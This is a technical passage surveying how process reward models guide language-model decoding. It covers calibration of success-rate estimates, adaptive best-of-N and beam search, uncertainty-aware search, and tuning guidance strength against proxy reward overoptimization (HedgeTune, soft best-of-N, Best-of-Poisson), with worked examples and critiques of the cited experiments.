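In beam search, the same rule can set how many partial solutions to keep. For example, if each one gets eight next steps and the target is 99%, a best candidate with an estimated chance of 0.5 needs 7 completions, so the decoder can keep only that one. If the two best candidates have chances of 0.3 and 0.28, the first needs 13 completions, more than the eight it would get, so the decoder keeps both. A second version of the rule fixes the number of partial solutions and varies how many next steps each one gets.

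### Why temperature scaling falls short

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for overconfident classifiers. A process reward model typically computes one logit for "good" and one for "bad", and its score is the softmax probability of "good". Temperature scaling divides both logits by a constant T, chosen on labelled data, before the softmax.

Temperature scaling can't correct the errors that matter most here, because a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 at any temperature T. A score of 0.9 falls to 0.63 at T = 4 and approaches 0.5 as T grows, but the true success rate on a hard problem may be 0.02.

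Isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the average success rate in its interval, can both map 0.9 to 0.02. But they give the same corrected score to every prefix that started with the same score. Park and colleagues fitted all these methods on MATH problems and found that they often helped with weak base models, whose scores were nearly all too high. The methods typically did badly on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which are much harder than the problems used for fitting.

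### Fitting a cautious estimate

Park and colleagues instead fine-tune the reward model to predict the measured success rates, so the correction can depend on the kind of problem and how far the solution has got. An ordinary fit would predict roughly the average rate of similar prefixes. Many of those prefixes succeed less often than average, and the sampling rule would give them too few samples, so the decoder needs an estimate that the true rate will usually exceed.

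Quantile regression provides one. For a chosen level β, the reward model outputs a number q, and the loss on a prefix with measured success rate p is

β × max(0, p − q) + (1 − β) × max(0, q − p)

At β = 0.1, the loss weights an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate. If q rises slightly, the loss grows at rate 0.9 on every prefix whose success rate is below q and shrinks at rate 0.1 on every prefix whose success rate is above it. These effects cancel when one prefix in ten has a success rate below q, so the fitted q is the 10% quantile of the success rates of similar prefixes.

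The fine-tuned model has three outputs, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and all three start at the original score. Park and colleagues train only the output layer and small additions to some of the network's weight matrices. The original score remains available with little overhead, and the decoder still uses that score to rank finished solutions in the best-of-N experiments. In those experiments, calibration changes how many solutions the decoder draws but does not correct the reward model's ranking errors.

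Measuring each prefix's success rate from only eight completions makes the 10% quantile overly cautious. Even if every prefix had a true rate of exactly 0.3, about a quarter of them would show zero or one success in eight, so the 10% quantile of the measured rates would be 1/8. At a target of 95%, the decoder would then draw 23 samples instead of 9. This uses more computation but does not reduce accuracy, and measuring more completions per prefix would reduce the extra caution.

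### Accuracy and samples saved

The main experiments use Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open process reward model, with a target of 99%, the 10% quantile and at most 64 samples. Any problem with an estimate below about 0.07 gets all 64 samples. In the table, the calibration errors are for the 50% quantile, and the last column shows the average number of samples as a share of 64. The R1 models are small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

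| Problems and base model | Calibration error, before → after | One sample | Best-of-64 | Adaptive | Samples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 64% |
| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 → 0.152 | 46.6% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 36% |
| MATH500, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 → 0.141 | 69.7% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 25% |
| MATH500, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% |
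| MATH500, R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 → 0.091 | 67.3% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 34% |
| MATH500, R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 31% |
| AIME, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.236 → 0.004 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 100% |
| AIME, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.284 → 0.078 | 2.7% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 97% |
| AIME, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.401 → 0.087 | 9.3% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 94% |
| AIME, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.355 → 0.098 | 8.9% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 91% |
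| AIME, R1-Llama-8B | 0.476 → 0.076 | 7.8% | 18.3% | 12.2% | 97% |
| AIME, R1-Qwen-7B | 0.508 → 0.069 | 14.1% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 96% |

On MATH500, the adaptive decoder used 36% to 77% fewer samples and lost 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy. On AIME it saved almost no samples, as it should on problems that the base models rarely solve. The AIME accuracies are too noisy to compare because there are only 60 problems. With Llama-3.2-1B, the adaptive decoder drew all 64 samples every time, and its accuracy still differed from that of best-of-64 by one problem.

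The large drop in calibration error on AIME is also weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because a model that always predicted almost no chance of success would have a low error there too. When every bin is weighted equally, the error for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME was still 0.40 after calibration, and the error on MATH500 rose slightly for two of the six models.

With raw scores, the rule drew barely more than one sample per problem for every base model, and accuracy stayed at the one-sample level. But best-of-N sets the number of samples before the base model has written anything, so the reward model has no steps to judge, and its near-certain raw scores are easy to improve on. Calibration helped less with Math-Shepherd, an older process reward model whose raw scores led to an average of 5.5 samples. For Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, accuracy was 84.4% with raw scores and 83.5% with calibrated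 ones, which also used slightly more samples. For R1-Llama-8B, calibration raised accuracy from 74.9% to 77.7% but needed about 20 samples per problem.

A developer could also save computation with a smaller fixed N. Park and colleagues don't claim that their adaptive decoder beats every such choice, but they argue that no fixed N suits all problems. On MATH500, the decoder drew about a quarter as many samples for problems at the easiest level as for those at the hardest. A developer who tuned N on easy problems would pick a value far too small for hard ones.

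### When extra samples do harm

The sampling rule relies on the reward model to recognise a correct solution once the base model has written one. ReasonEval, a third process reward model, was poor at choosing between finished solutions, even though its raw scores were fairly well calibrated. With R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, accuracy fell as the number of samples rose, because each extra sample was another chance for the reward model to overrate a wrong answer. A single sample was right 75.6% of the time. The uncalibrated rule reached 71.9% with about five samples per problem, the adaptive decoder 70.2% with about 11, and best-of-64 only 62.8%.

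Here the number of samples acts as the guidance strength, so the reward model can again dominate the base model. Adaptive sampling draws fewer samples on easy problems but the maximum number on hard ones, where the reward model is least reliable. Park and colleagues acknowledge that giving the hardest problems the largest budget may be optimistic, and suggest that a system could instead decline to answer or pass the problem to a stronger model.

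The most striking results came from beam search with R1-Llama-8B on MATH500 and the Qwen reward model. The fixed-width search got 70.2% right, while adaptive searches with 36% and 40% of its computation got 83.2% and 85.4%. One likely reason is that errors in the step scores eliminate more good partial solutions in a wider search, though the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. For the four base models that don't imitate R1, accuracy changed by about two points or less. Park and colleagues ran each beam search only once and, to save time, applied it only at every fifth step.

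### Predicting the whole range of success rates

Quantile regression requires the developer to fix the quantile levels before training. The model also fits each level separately, so its 90% quantile can fall below its 50% quantile. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with conditional optimal transport.

Optimal transport finds the map that moves one probability distribution onto another with the least total movement, under a chosen measure of distance. When the values lie on a line and the measure is squared distance, the optimal map keeps the points in order. Such a map can serve as a quantile function, which gives the success rate at any confidence level. Ma and colleagues learn a map from the reward model's scores to the measured success rates. The map also takes the reward model's internal state as input, so it can differ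 between prefixes. They construct it as the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension such a gradient never decreases, so the quantiles can't cross.

A decoder that has the whole distribution can average the chance of success over it instead of relying on one cautious number. Suppose a problem's success rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average rate is 0.5, and for a target of 95% the sampling rule then gives 5 samples. But with 5 samples the average chance of a correct solution is only 70%, because the 0.1 case usually fails. Averaging the chance of success over both cases shows that reaching 95% takes 22 samples.

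With the Qwen reward model, the transport method lowered the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted success rates, by an average of 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME. Quantile regression lowered it by 25% and 47%. However, Ma and colleagues built their quantile regression from a single linear layer on the reward model's internal states, with 11 quantile levels, which is simpler than the version Park and colleagues used. The two papers also report different starting errors for nominally the same test. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, Park and colleagues reduced the Brier score from 0.414 to 0.069, and Ma and colleagues from 0.716 to 0.295. The MATH500 comparison also includes problems used for training. The transport method therefore beat Ma and colleagues' version of quantile regression, but nobody has shown that it beats Park and colleagues' version.

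The transport method also failed badly in one setting, Math-Shepherd on AIME, where its Brier score was 52% worse on average than that of the raw scores. Quantile regression's was 62% worse. For R1-Qwen-7B, the Brier score rose from 0.172 to 0.466. Ma and colleagues note that the method depends on the reward model's ranking quality and is sensitive to a change in the kind of problem. A developer would therefore need some graded problems of the new kind before trusting either correction.

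### Treating successes as counts

Neither method removes the noise in the measured success rates. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train on the counts instead. For each prefix, their reward model predicts an average success rate μ and a concentration κ, which together define a Beta distribution over the true rate. Its standard deviation is

√( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

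At μ = 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.26 for κ = 2 and 0.10 for κ = 20. Training maximises the probability of the observed count, such as 11 correct completions out of 16. A confident prediction far from the count has a high loss, while a vague one has a moderate loss wherever the count falls. The model can thus learn which prefixes it scores reliably, without treating 11/16 as the exact success probability.

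Their decoder starts with a small batch of solutions and ranks them by the average μ minus a multiple of its standard deviation, which penalises uncertainty. It stops if the top solution's lower confidence bound is above every rival's upper bound. Otherwise it picks the rival with the highest upper bound, so uncertainty makes a solution more likely to receive further computation. It cuts that solution at a weak or uncertain step and has the base model write new continuations from there. On four benchmarks of maths and science problems with images, this method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than best-of-16 and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

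### Keeping doubtful steps in the search

Always penalising uncertain scores during a search can remove correct but unusual lines of reasoning, whose scores may be uncertain only because the reward model's training data contained little like them. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, measured this loss on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with Mistral 7B as the base model. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the final solutions is correct. With one solution per problem, search guided by a value model, which predicts whether a partial solution will succeed, covered 75.4% of problems, compared with 52.9% for plain sampling. With 16 solutions, guided search covered 85.8% and plain sampling covered 90.8%, because the guided search had discarded correct paths that the value model scored too low.

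Yu and colleagues replace the value model's single output with a small ensemble in the last layer. (Other ensembles score whole responses with several separate reward models.) For a partial solution with internal state x, the predicted value is

v = x·b + x·(W + W₀)·ζ

The first term is the ordinary prediction. In the second, ζ is a random list of ten numbers, one for each member of the ensemble, W₀ is a matrix of random numbers that stay fixed, and W is a matrix that training adjusts. Each member is trained to predict the right label both when the model adds the member's contribution to the ordinary prediction and when it subtracts it. The member can do both only if its contribution is near zero, so W learns to cancel W₀ on text like the training data. On unfamiliar text the cancellation is incomplete, and v varies with ζ. One pass through the large network is enough to compute v for many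 values of ζ.

The selection rule extends Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between options of uncertain value. The decoder draws one ζ, uses it to compute v for every candidate, and keeps the candidate with the highest v. It then draws a new ζ and repeats until it has enough different candidates. Each candidate's chance of having the highest v in a draw equals the probability, according to the ensemble, that it is the best of the set.

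Suppose candidate A has an average value of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and candidate B has an average of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.25. A decoder that subtracts one standard deviation from the average always prefers A (0.65 to 0.30), while one that adds it always prefers B (0.80 to 0.75). If the values are independent and normally distributed, Thompson sampling picks B over A in about 28% of draws, so a search that keeps several candidates often retains B.

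With 16 solutions, this search covered 90.5% of the problems, almost five points more than ordinary value-guided search. A test on saved sets of candidates showed that the gain came from discarding every correct path less often. The new rule reduced such cases by 14% where correct paths were rare and by 6% elsewhere. Ranking candidates by the average plus one standard deviation did worse than ignoring uncertainty, so adding a bonus for uncertainty is not a good substitute for sampling.

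Still, plain sampling covered 90.8% with 16 solutions and no value model. It also took much less computation, since the guided search wrote eight candidate steps for every one it kept. The uncertainty-aware search had its clearest advantage over both at eight solutions, where it covered 87.5%, compared with 84.7% for plain sampling and 84.0% for ordinary guided search. Coverage does not show which solution the system would finally return.

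### When exploring is reasonable

With a single solution per problem, exploring lowered coverage from 75.4% to 67.8%. A decoder that keeps only one path can't recover if it follows a doubtful step that turns out to be wrong, whereas a decoder with eight or sixteen paths can lose a few and still succeed. Exploring also helps only if the results are checked with something more reliable than the step score, such as a program's tests or an answer that the system can verify. Without such a check, the same reward model that gave a step an uncertain score also picks the final answer.

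*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which exploring by favoring uncertain steps would have backfired. A process reward model scored a step with a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct step at 0.76. Across repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, the standard deviation was about 0.18 for the wrong step's scores and about 0.03 for the correct step's. Subtracting one standard deviation from each original score puts the correct step ahead, 0.73 to 0.67, while adding one widens the wrong step's lead.

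If a step has an uncertain score but might rival the best of the reliably scored steps, their method scores it several more times, then divides the next round of generation according to the average scores. The extra scoring adds little time, because in their setup generating one step took about as long as 18 scoring passes. Their proof that such a search loses less accuracy over many steps assumes that the scores are right on average. Averaging more passes removes random variation but not a shared bias, and Park and colleagues found such a bias on hard problems. If the reward model consistently overrates a step, only finishing the solution and checking the answer will reveal the mistake.

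Yu and colleagues also report that uncertainty estimates helped little on the harder MATH problems, where their value models performed poorly. They recommend improving the value model first.

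## Choosing one guidance strength from a sample of true scores

A developer who can check some finished answers can also use them to choose one overall guidance strength. The developer scores a sample of responses with both the reward model and a measure treated as true quality, then uses the paired scores to find the point where stronger guidance stops helping. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, by Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, turns this idea into a procedure called HedgeTune, which keeps the reward model's ranking of responses and tunes a single number, such as N in best-of-N.

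### The hacking threshold

The hacking threshold is defined for any decoding method with a single parameter that, when increased, raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence from the base model. It is the parameter value above which the average true reward falls while the average proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising.

Like rank calibration, HedgeTune replaces a response's proxy reward with its rank u. Let r(u) be the average true reward of responses at rank u, and suppose that

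r(u) = u − 0.8u²⁰

The reward model ranks most responses accurately because the second term is negligible until u gets close to 1. True reward peaks at 0.82 around rank 0.86, then drops steeply to 0.2 for the response that the reward model scores highest.

Under best-of-N, whose output rank has the density N·u^(N−1), the average of u^k is N/(N + k). The average true reward is therefore

f(N) = N/(N + 1) − 0.8N/(N + 20)

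| N | Average proxy rank | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.462 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.673 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.642 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.552 |
| 36 | 0.973 | 0.459 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.323 |

The slope of f is 1/(N + 1)² − 16/(N + 20)², which is zero when N + 20 = 4(N + 1), or N ≈ 5.33. The best whole-number value of N is 5. From N = 36 on, the output is worse than a single unguided response, but a developer watching only the proxy reward would see steady improvement.

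### One turning point, or several

Khalaf and colleagues prove a theorem about the shape of this curve. It applies when a higher setting always shifts probability towards higher ranks in a regular way, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one rises steadily with rank, and when a related condition holds on how the density responds to the dial. Best-of-N qualifies. The theorem states that average true reward then either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. Which of four regimes applies depends, in their analysis, on whether true reward is rising or falling at the two ends of the rank scale:

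| Regime | At the lowest ranks | At the highest ranks | Average true reward as guidance strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rising | rising | rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | rising | falling | rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | falling | rising | falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | falling | falling | falls throughout |

The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Adding 0.8u⁴⁰⁰ to the example gives a true reward that recovers among the highest-ranked responses. Under best-of-N, its average is 0.684 at N = 6, 0.483 at N = 100 and 0.786 at N = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. Under the classification, this case would count as monotonic improvement, because true reward is rising at both ends. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with the guidance strength.

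The conclusion does hold when r(u) has a single peak, and for best-of-N the argument is short. Integrating by parts gives the slope of the curve as

f′(N) = ∫ r′(u) · ln(1/u) · u^N du

Suppose r rises up to rank u₀ and falls above it. Dividing the slope by u₀^N keeps its sign and turns u^N into (u/u₀)^N. As N grows, this factor shrinks below u₀, where r′ is positive, and grows above u₀, where r′ is negative. The divided slope can therefore only fall, so it crosses zero at most once.

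This matters because HedgeTune looks for a point where the slope is zero. A curve with a single peak has only one such point, but if the curve turns several times, the procedure could stop at a minor peak or even at the bottom of a dip. A developer can check for this by using the same sample of scores to estimate the true reward at every setting and plotting the whole curve.

### How HedgeTune finds the threshold

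The procedure for best-of-N has five steps:

1. Collect responses from the base model and give each one a proxy score and a true score.
2. Replace each proxy score by its rank u among the sample.
3. Pair each rank with the true score of the same response.
4. For a trial value of N, add up the true scores, weighting each by how fast the probability of its rank changes as N increases.
5. Adjust N by bisection or Newton's method until this sum is zero, then round to a whole number.

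The condition in step 5 is

∫ r(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + N ln u is positive when the rank u is above e^(−1/N) and negative when it is below, so raising N moves probability from responses below that rank to responses above it. At the threshold value of N, the responses that gain probability are, on average, exactly as good as those that lose it. In the example, the dividing rank at the threshold is 0.83.

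One sample is enough for every candidate value of N, so there is no need to run the decoder at each one. But the estimate is poor at large N, because best-of-N then depends on the top few ranks and a random sample contains few such responses. The average at N, computed from M scored responses, is about as precise as a plain average of M(2N − 1)/N² responses. With 1,000 scored responses, that is 360 at N = 5 and about 20 at N = 100.

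### Tuning soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N has two dials, the number of samples and the guidance strength w. HedgeTune keeps N fixed and tunes w. The decoder picks candidate i with probability pᵢ proportional to exp(w·uᵢ). If w rises slightly, pᵢ changes at the rate

pᵢ × (uᵢ − average rank of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities)

so the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true reward and rank within that set of candidates. The best w makes this covariance zero on average over many sets.

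In the example, a set with responses at ranks 0.30 and 0.80 has a positive covariance because the higher-ranked response is also better. A set with responses at ranks 0.80 and 0.99 has a negative covariance because their true rewards are 0.79 and 0.34, respectively. A larger w helps on the first set and hurts on the second.

In the example, soft best-of-N with 100 samples and w = 6.5 reaches an average true reward of about 0.66, while ordinary best-of-100 reaches 0.323. Soft selection avoids nearly all of the loss in true reward. But ordinary best-of-5 does slightly better, at 0.673, with a twentieth of the samples, so a developer who can choose N freely may not need w.

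Tuning w is also harder. The theorem about a single turning point does not cover soft best-of-N, and Khalaf and colleagues report that simple estimates of its output distribution made the calculation numerically unstable.

### Best-of-Poisson

Best-of-Poisson makes guidance strength continuously adjustable with a single parameter, μ, by randomizing the number of samples. It draws n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates n′ + 1 responses, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The extra response ensures that there is something to return even when n′ = 0.

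The chance that all the responses have a rank of at most u is u for the guaranteed response times the average of u^n′ for the rest, which is e^(−μ(1−u)). Differentiating the product gives the density of the output's rank:

(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1))

This closely resembles the reward-tilted distribution on the rank scale, whose density is proportional to e^(wu). When μ and w give the same average rank, the two KL divergences from the base model differ by at most 0.007. Matching the average rank of a tilt with w = 10 requires μ ≈ 8.9, which means just under ten samples per prompt on average. This is far fewer than soft best-of-N needs, since it approaches the tilted distribution only as its number of samples grows large.

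However, the tilted distribution is optimal only for the proxy reward. In the example, the best tilt has an average true reward of 0.657, compared with 0.660 for the best Best-of-Poisson setting and 0.673 for best-of-5. The order would differ for another r(u), but being closer to the ideal tilt of a flawed score does not by itself increase a decoder's true reward.

### Two experiments with known true scores

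In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues created the fault in the reward model themselves. They had a small Pythia language model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and used a summary reward model's scores as the true reward. The proxy reward matched the true reward except among the top-scoring summaries, where it fell as the true reward rose. They varied the size of this group from the top 20% to the top 5%.

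Under both best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson, true reward rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. Even when the fault affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned w achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N at about 50 or more samples. "True reward" here means the chance that the chosen summary scores at least 10% higher than a random one, so the result does not measure how much better the summaries were.

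The second experiment used reward models whose faults arose in training. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, served as the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues used its scores to label pairs of responses, then trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs. For half the proxies, they flipped a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

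Reward hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and with fewer training pairs. Some proxies matched AlpacaRM so poorly that true reward fell from the start, and the best setting was the base model itself (N = 1 or w = 0). With a few others, true reward stayed flat or fell at first and rose only at high N. Where hacking occurred, soft best-of-N with a tuned w reached the same peak true reward as best-of-N, then stayed nearly level as N increased.

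Soft selection therefore protected against the harm of drawing too many samples, but did not raise the best achievable result. Both experiments also used the same responses to plot the curve and to find its peak. Neither measured the gain from the chosen strength on a separate set of prompts, which a developer would need to know.

### What the true scores cost

The second experiment required about ten million true scores, which an automatic judge can supply but human annotators can't. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, or a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every request. HedgeTune makes sense when true scores can be collected once but not for every response. If they could be computed each time, the decoder could select responses by them directly.

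Any fault in the judge carries over to the chosen strength. If both the judge and the reward model favour padded answers, the curve will keep rising as the answers get longer, and the procedure will select stronger guidance. Using problems with checkable answers avoids this. When a developer has only preference labels, Khalaf and colleagues recommend an ordinary search over settings instead.

### How much theory supports softer selection

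Soft best-of-N stays level at high N because w limits how far it can move from the base model. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that for rewards between 0 and R its KL divergence is at most

log( N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−wR)) )

As N grows, this bound approaches wR but never exceeds it. Ordinary best-of-N corresponds to an infinite w, and its bound is log N, which grows without limit.

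They also bound the regret, meaning the gap in average true reward between the decoder and a decoder that always returns the best response. For soft best-of-N, the regret is at most

√ε_w · (√C_proxy + √C_true) + 2R·√( ½ log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/N) ) + log(C_true)/w

C_true is one divided by the probability that the base model writes a response with the highest true reward, and C_proxy is defined the same way for the highest proxy reward. The quantity ε_w measures the reward model's squared error. Near w = 0 it is the average squared error over the base model's responses, and as w grows it approaches the largest squared error on any response.

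The middle term comes from having only N samples and vanishes as N grows. A larger w shrinks the last term, which is the loss from not always picking the top response, but it raises ε_w, because sharper selection is more affected by the reward model's worst mistakes. Best-of-N removes the last term, but its error term is the reward model's largest error. Soft selection therefore has the better bound when the reward model is usually accurate but occasionally badly wrong.

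This compares upper limits on regret, not actual regrets, so a method with the lower limit can still do worse. For long answers, the limits are also too high to be informative. If the base model writes a best response once in a million attempts and √ε_w is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the first term alone is 200, but regret cannot exceed 1. With four equally likely answers, the first term is 0.4, which does constrain the regret.

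*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified model that can be solved analytically. With 50 samples, the error was lowest at an intermediate temperature. As the reward departed further from the truth, the best temperature rose, which made selection gentler.

Aminian and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a language model with one billion parameters answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. A strong or a weak reward model guided the selection of answers, and GPT-4o rated how harmless the chosen answers were. With the weak reward model, quality fell at large N, but it fell less with softer selection. The ratings are open to doubt because the instructions to GPT-4o defined scores of 0, 1 and 2 but asked it to reply with 1, 2 or 3.

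### Prompts unlike the tuning set

Suppose half the prompts in the tuning sample follow the earlier example, and on the other half the reward model is always right, so r(u) = u. The best single N for the mixture is 9. With N = 9, the true score is 0.652 on the first half, compared with the 0.673 possible at a different N. It is 0.900 on the second half, where every further sample would raise it.

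The losses are much larger if the tuning sample contains no prompts of one kind. A developer who tuned only on the second kind would find no threshold and would draw as many samples as the budget allowed. At N = 100, prompts of the first kind would then get 0.323, less than with no guidance, and the tuning data would not show this loss.

In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) extend HedgeTune from one strength to a set of weights on several scores, including the base model's own log-probability. Their method takes a small set of prompts with true scores for the sampled responses, computes the average true reward that soft selection would achieve, and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to increase this average. They explicitly assume that the tuning prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the system will receive in use. They also add an optional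 penalty on large weights, because the average sometimes approaches its maximum only as the weights grow without limit, as it would on prompts where the reward model is always right.

Another approach sets the strength separately for each prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that no fixed setting can be right, because prompts differ in how their proxy rewards bunch near the maximum. Its decoder estimates this bunching from the candidates' proxy scores, so it needs no true scores when it runs. It selects sharply when few responses score near the top and cautiously when many do, moving between exponential weights and gentler ones derived from a chi-squared penalty. But the shape of the score distribution doesn't show whether the top scores on a given prompt are mistaken, so the method relies on a general link between that shape and the risk of reward hacking. HedgeTune could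 not use the shape because it works with ranks, which don't preserve it.

### A test on robot control

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection and fitted weights on a task where the outcome is directly observable. The base model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. At each decision it proposes N short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicts the result of each. The verifier's score weights predicted safety and progress equally. The robot carries out the top-scoring sequence for five control steps, then the process repeats.

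The test introduced three kinds of error into the simulator used for scoring. One added random errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, and the other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The test covered 60 cases with ten repetitions each. Success meant finishing the task without breaking any safety constraint.

With an accurate verifier, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share of runs with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty verifiers, safe completion still rose on average, to 47.0%, but violations fell only to 9.1%. In some groups the benefit reversed. On the hardest tasks near a simulated human hand, with the over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups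 after seeing the results, though this drop persisted when they increased the repetitions to 18.

More candidates also gave the verifier more chances to be wrong about safety. One rule considers only sequences the verifier predicts to be safe. With position errors, this rule chose an unsafe sequence 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75, on the same saved decisions.

They then held N at 75 and tried soft best-of-N with strengths of 0.5, 2, 8 and 16, measured relative to the typical spread of scores under each kind of error. The table gives safe completion, then violations, with the strength they singled out for each kind of error.

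| Verifier error | Best-of-75 | Soft best-of-75 | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% | 2 |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% | 16 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% | 8 |

No single strength was best on both measures under every kind of error, and the gains were modest. At a strength of 0.5, most of the benefit of steering disappeared. Each percentage comes from 600 runs, so the safe completion rates have a margin of error of about three points either way. Using the same runs to pick the best of four strengths and to measure its gain also exaggerates that gain slightly, through the same winner's curse that affects the decoder.

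Khattar and colleagues also used the SLOP procedure to fit new weights for safety and progress. For each of the two arm errors, they fitted the weights on three cases and tested them on the other 57. When the arm responded too strongly, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% and violations fell from 5.4% to 4.4%. When it responded too weakly, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. For the position errors, they fitted and tested the weights on the same 60 cases, and the procedure set the safety weight to zero. Safe completion rose by about two percentage points, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%.

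Three cases are a very small tuning set, and the comparison changed the strength of guidance as well as the balance between safety and progress. The decoder applied the fitted weights at 16 times the strength used to optimise them. In the weak-arm test, the resulting selection was still three to four times weaker than with the original weights. The poor result in that test could therefore come from unrepresentative tuning cases, the change in strength, or both.

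## Setting the reward weight separately for each token

A reward weight tuned on a sample of true scores still applies equally to every token. Some tokens determine how a solution proceeds, while others only complete a name or a phrase. To weight them differently, a decoder needs a meaningful reward for each candidate token. ARGS lacks such rewards because its reward model was trained on finished responses but has to score partial ones.

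### A reward model that scores every token

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, obtain such rewards by giving the reward model the form of a language model. At each step it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the reward of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

r(y) = sum over t of log π_r(token t, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

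Training uses ordinary preference pairs and the usual loss, so it raises this sum for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. One pass through the reward model then scores the whole vocabulary. The decoder samples each token with probability proportional to

π₀(token) × π_r(token)^w

which is the fixed-weight token rule with log π_r as the reward.

Requiring rewards to be log-probabilities doesn't, in principle, limit which preferences they can represent. Any reward function can be put in this form by subtracting the logarithm of the sum of exp(r) over all responses to the prompt, which doesn't change comparisons between those responses. But this argument applies to whole responses, and GenARM's token-by-token sampling still doesn't exactly match the reward-tilted distribution, because the token probabilities in π_r don't account for the base model. A token can therefore get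 a high reward because of continuations that the base model would almost never produce.

Xu and colleagues tested GenARM on 300 dialogue prompts, using the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model from the ARGS experiments as the base model. GPT-4 preferred GenARM to ARGS in 65% of comparisons and ARGS to GenARM in 26%, and the two methods took about the same time per response. Against the same base model fine-tuned with DPO, a standard preference-training method, GenARM won 48% of comparisons and lost 45%. A 7-billion-parameter reward model could also guide a 70-billion-parameter base model, recovering more than 70% of the improvement that DPO gave the larger model.

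### Why one weight did not fit

These dialogue results used w = 1. ARGS produced gibberish at its usual weight of 1.5 when Xu and colleagues ran it on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general instructions. They lowered the weight until the gibberish stopped, at 0.4. They suspect that the reward model's errors on partial text matter more in long answers, but the base model and the reward model had also changed, so the task may not be the only cause.

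Rai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TARo*, made a cleaner comparison by varying the weight in GenARM itself. Their weight, α, runs from 0 (base model alone) to 1 (reward model alone). The best α differed between MATH500 and AlpacaEval, and between Llama and Qwen models. At α = 0.5, guidance lowered the MATH500 accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B from 60.8% to 56.4%. The reward model in that pair had only half a billion parameters and solved 24.2% of the problems by itself, so equal weight was probably too much.

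TARo (token-level adaptive routing) replaces the fixed α with a new value at every step, computed by a small network called the router.

### Two formulas for the mixture

What α does depends on what the decoder mixes, and Rai and colleagues give two formulas. Their description of the router mixes logits:

z = (1 − α) × z_base + α × z_reward

Their final statement of the decoding rule mixes probabilities:

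π = (1 − α) × π_base + α × π_reward

The two can choose different tokens. Suppose only three tokens are possible and α = 0.5:

| Token | Base model | Reward model | Mixing probabilities | Mixing logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.355 | 0.183 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.290 | 0.634 |
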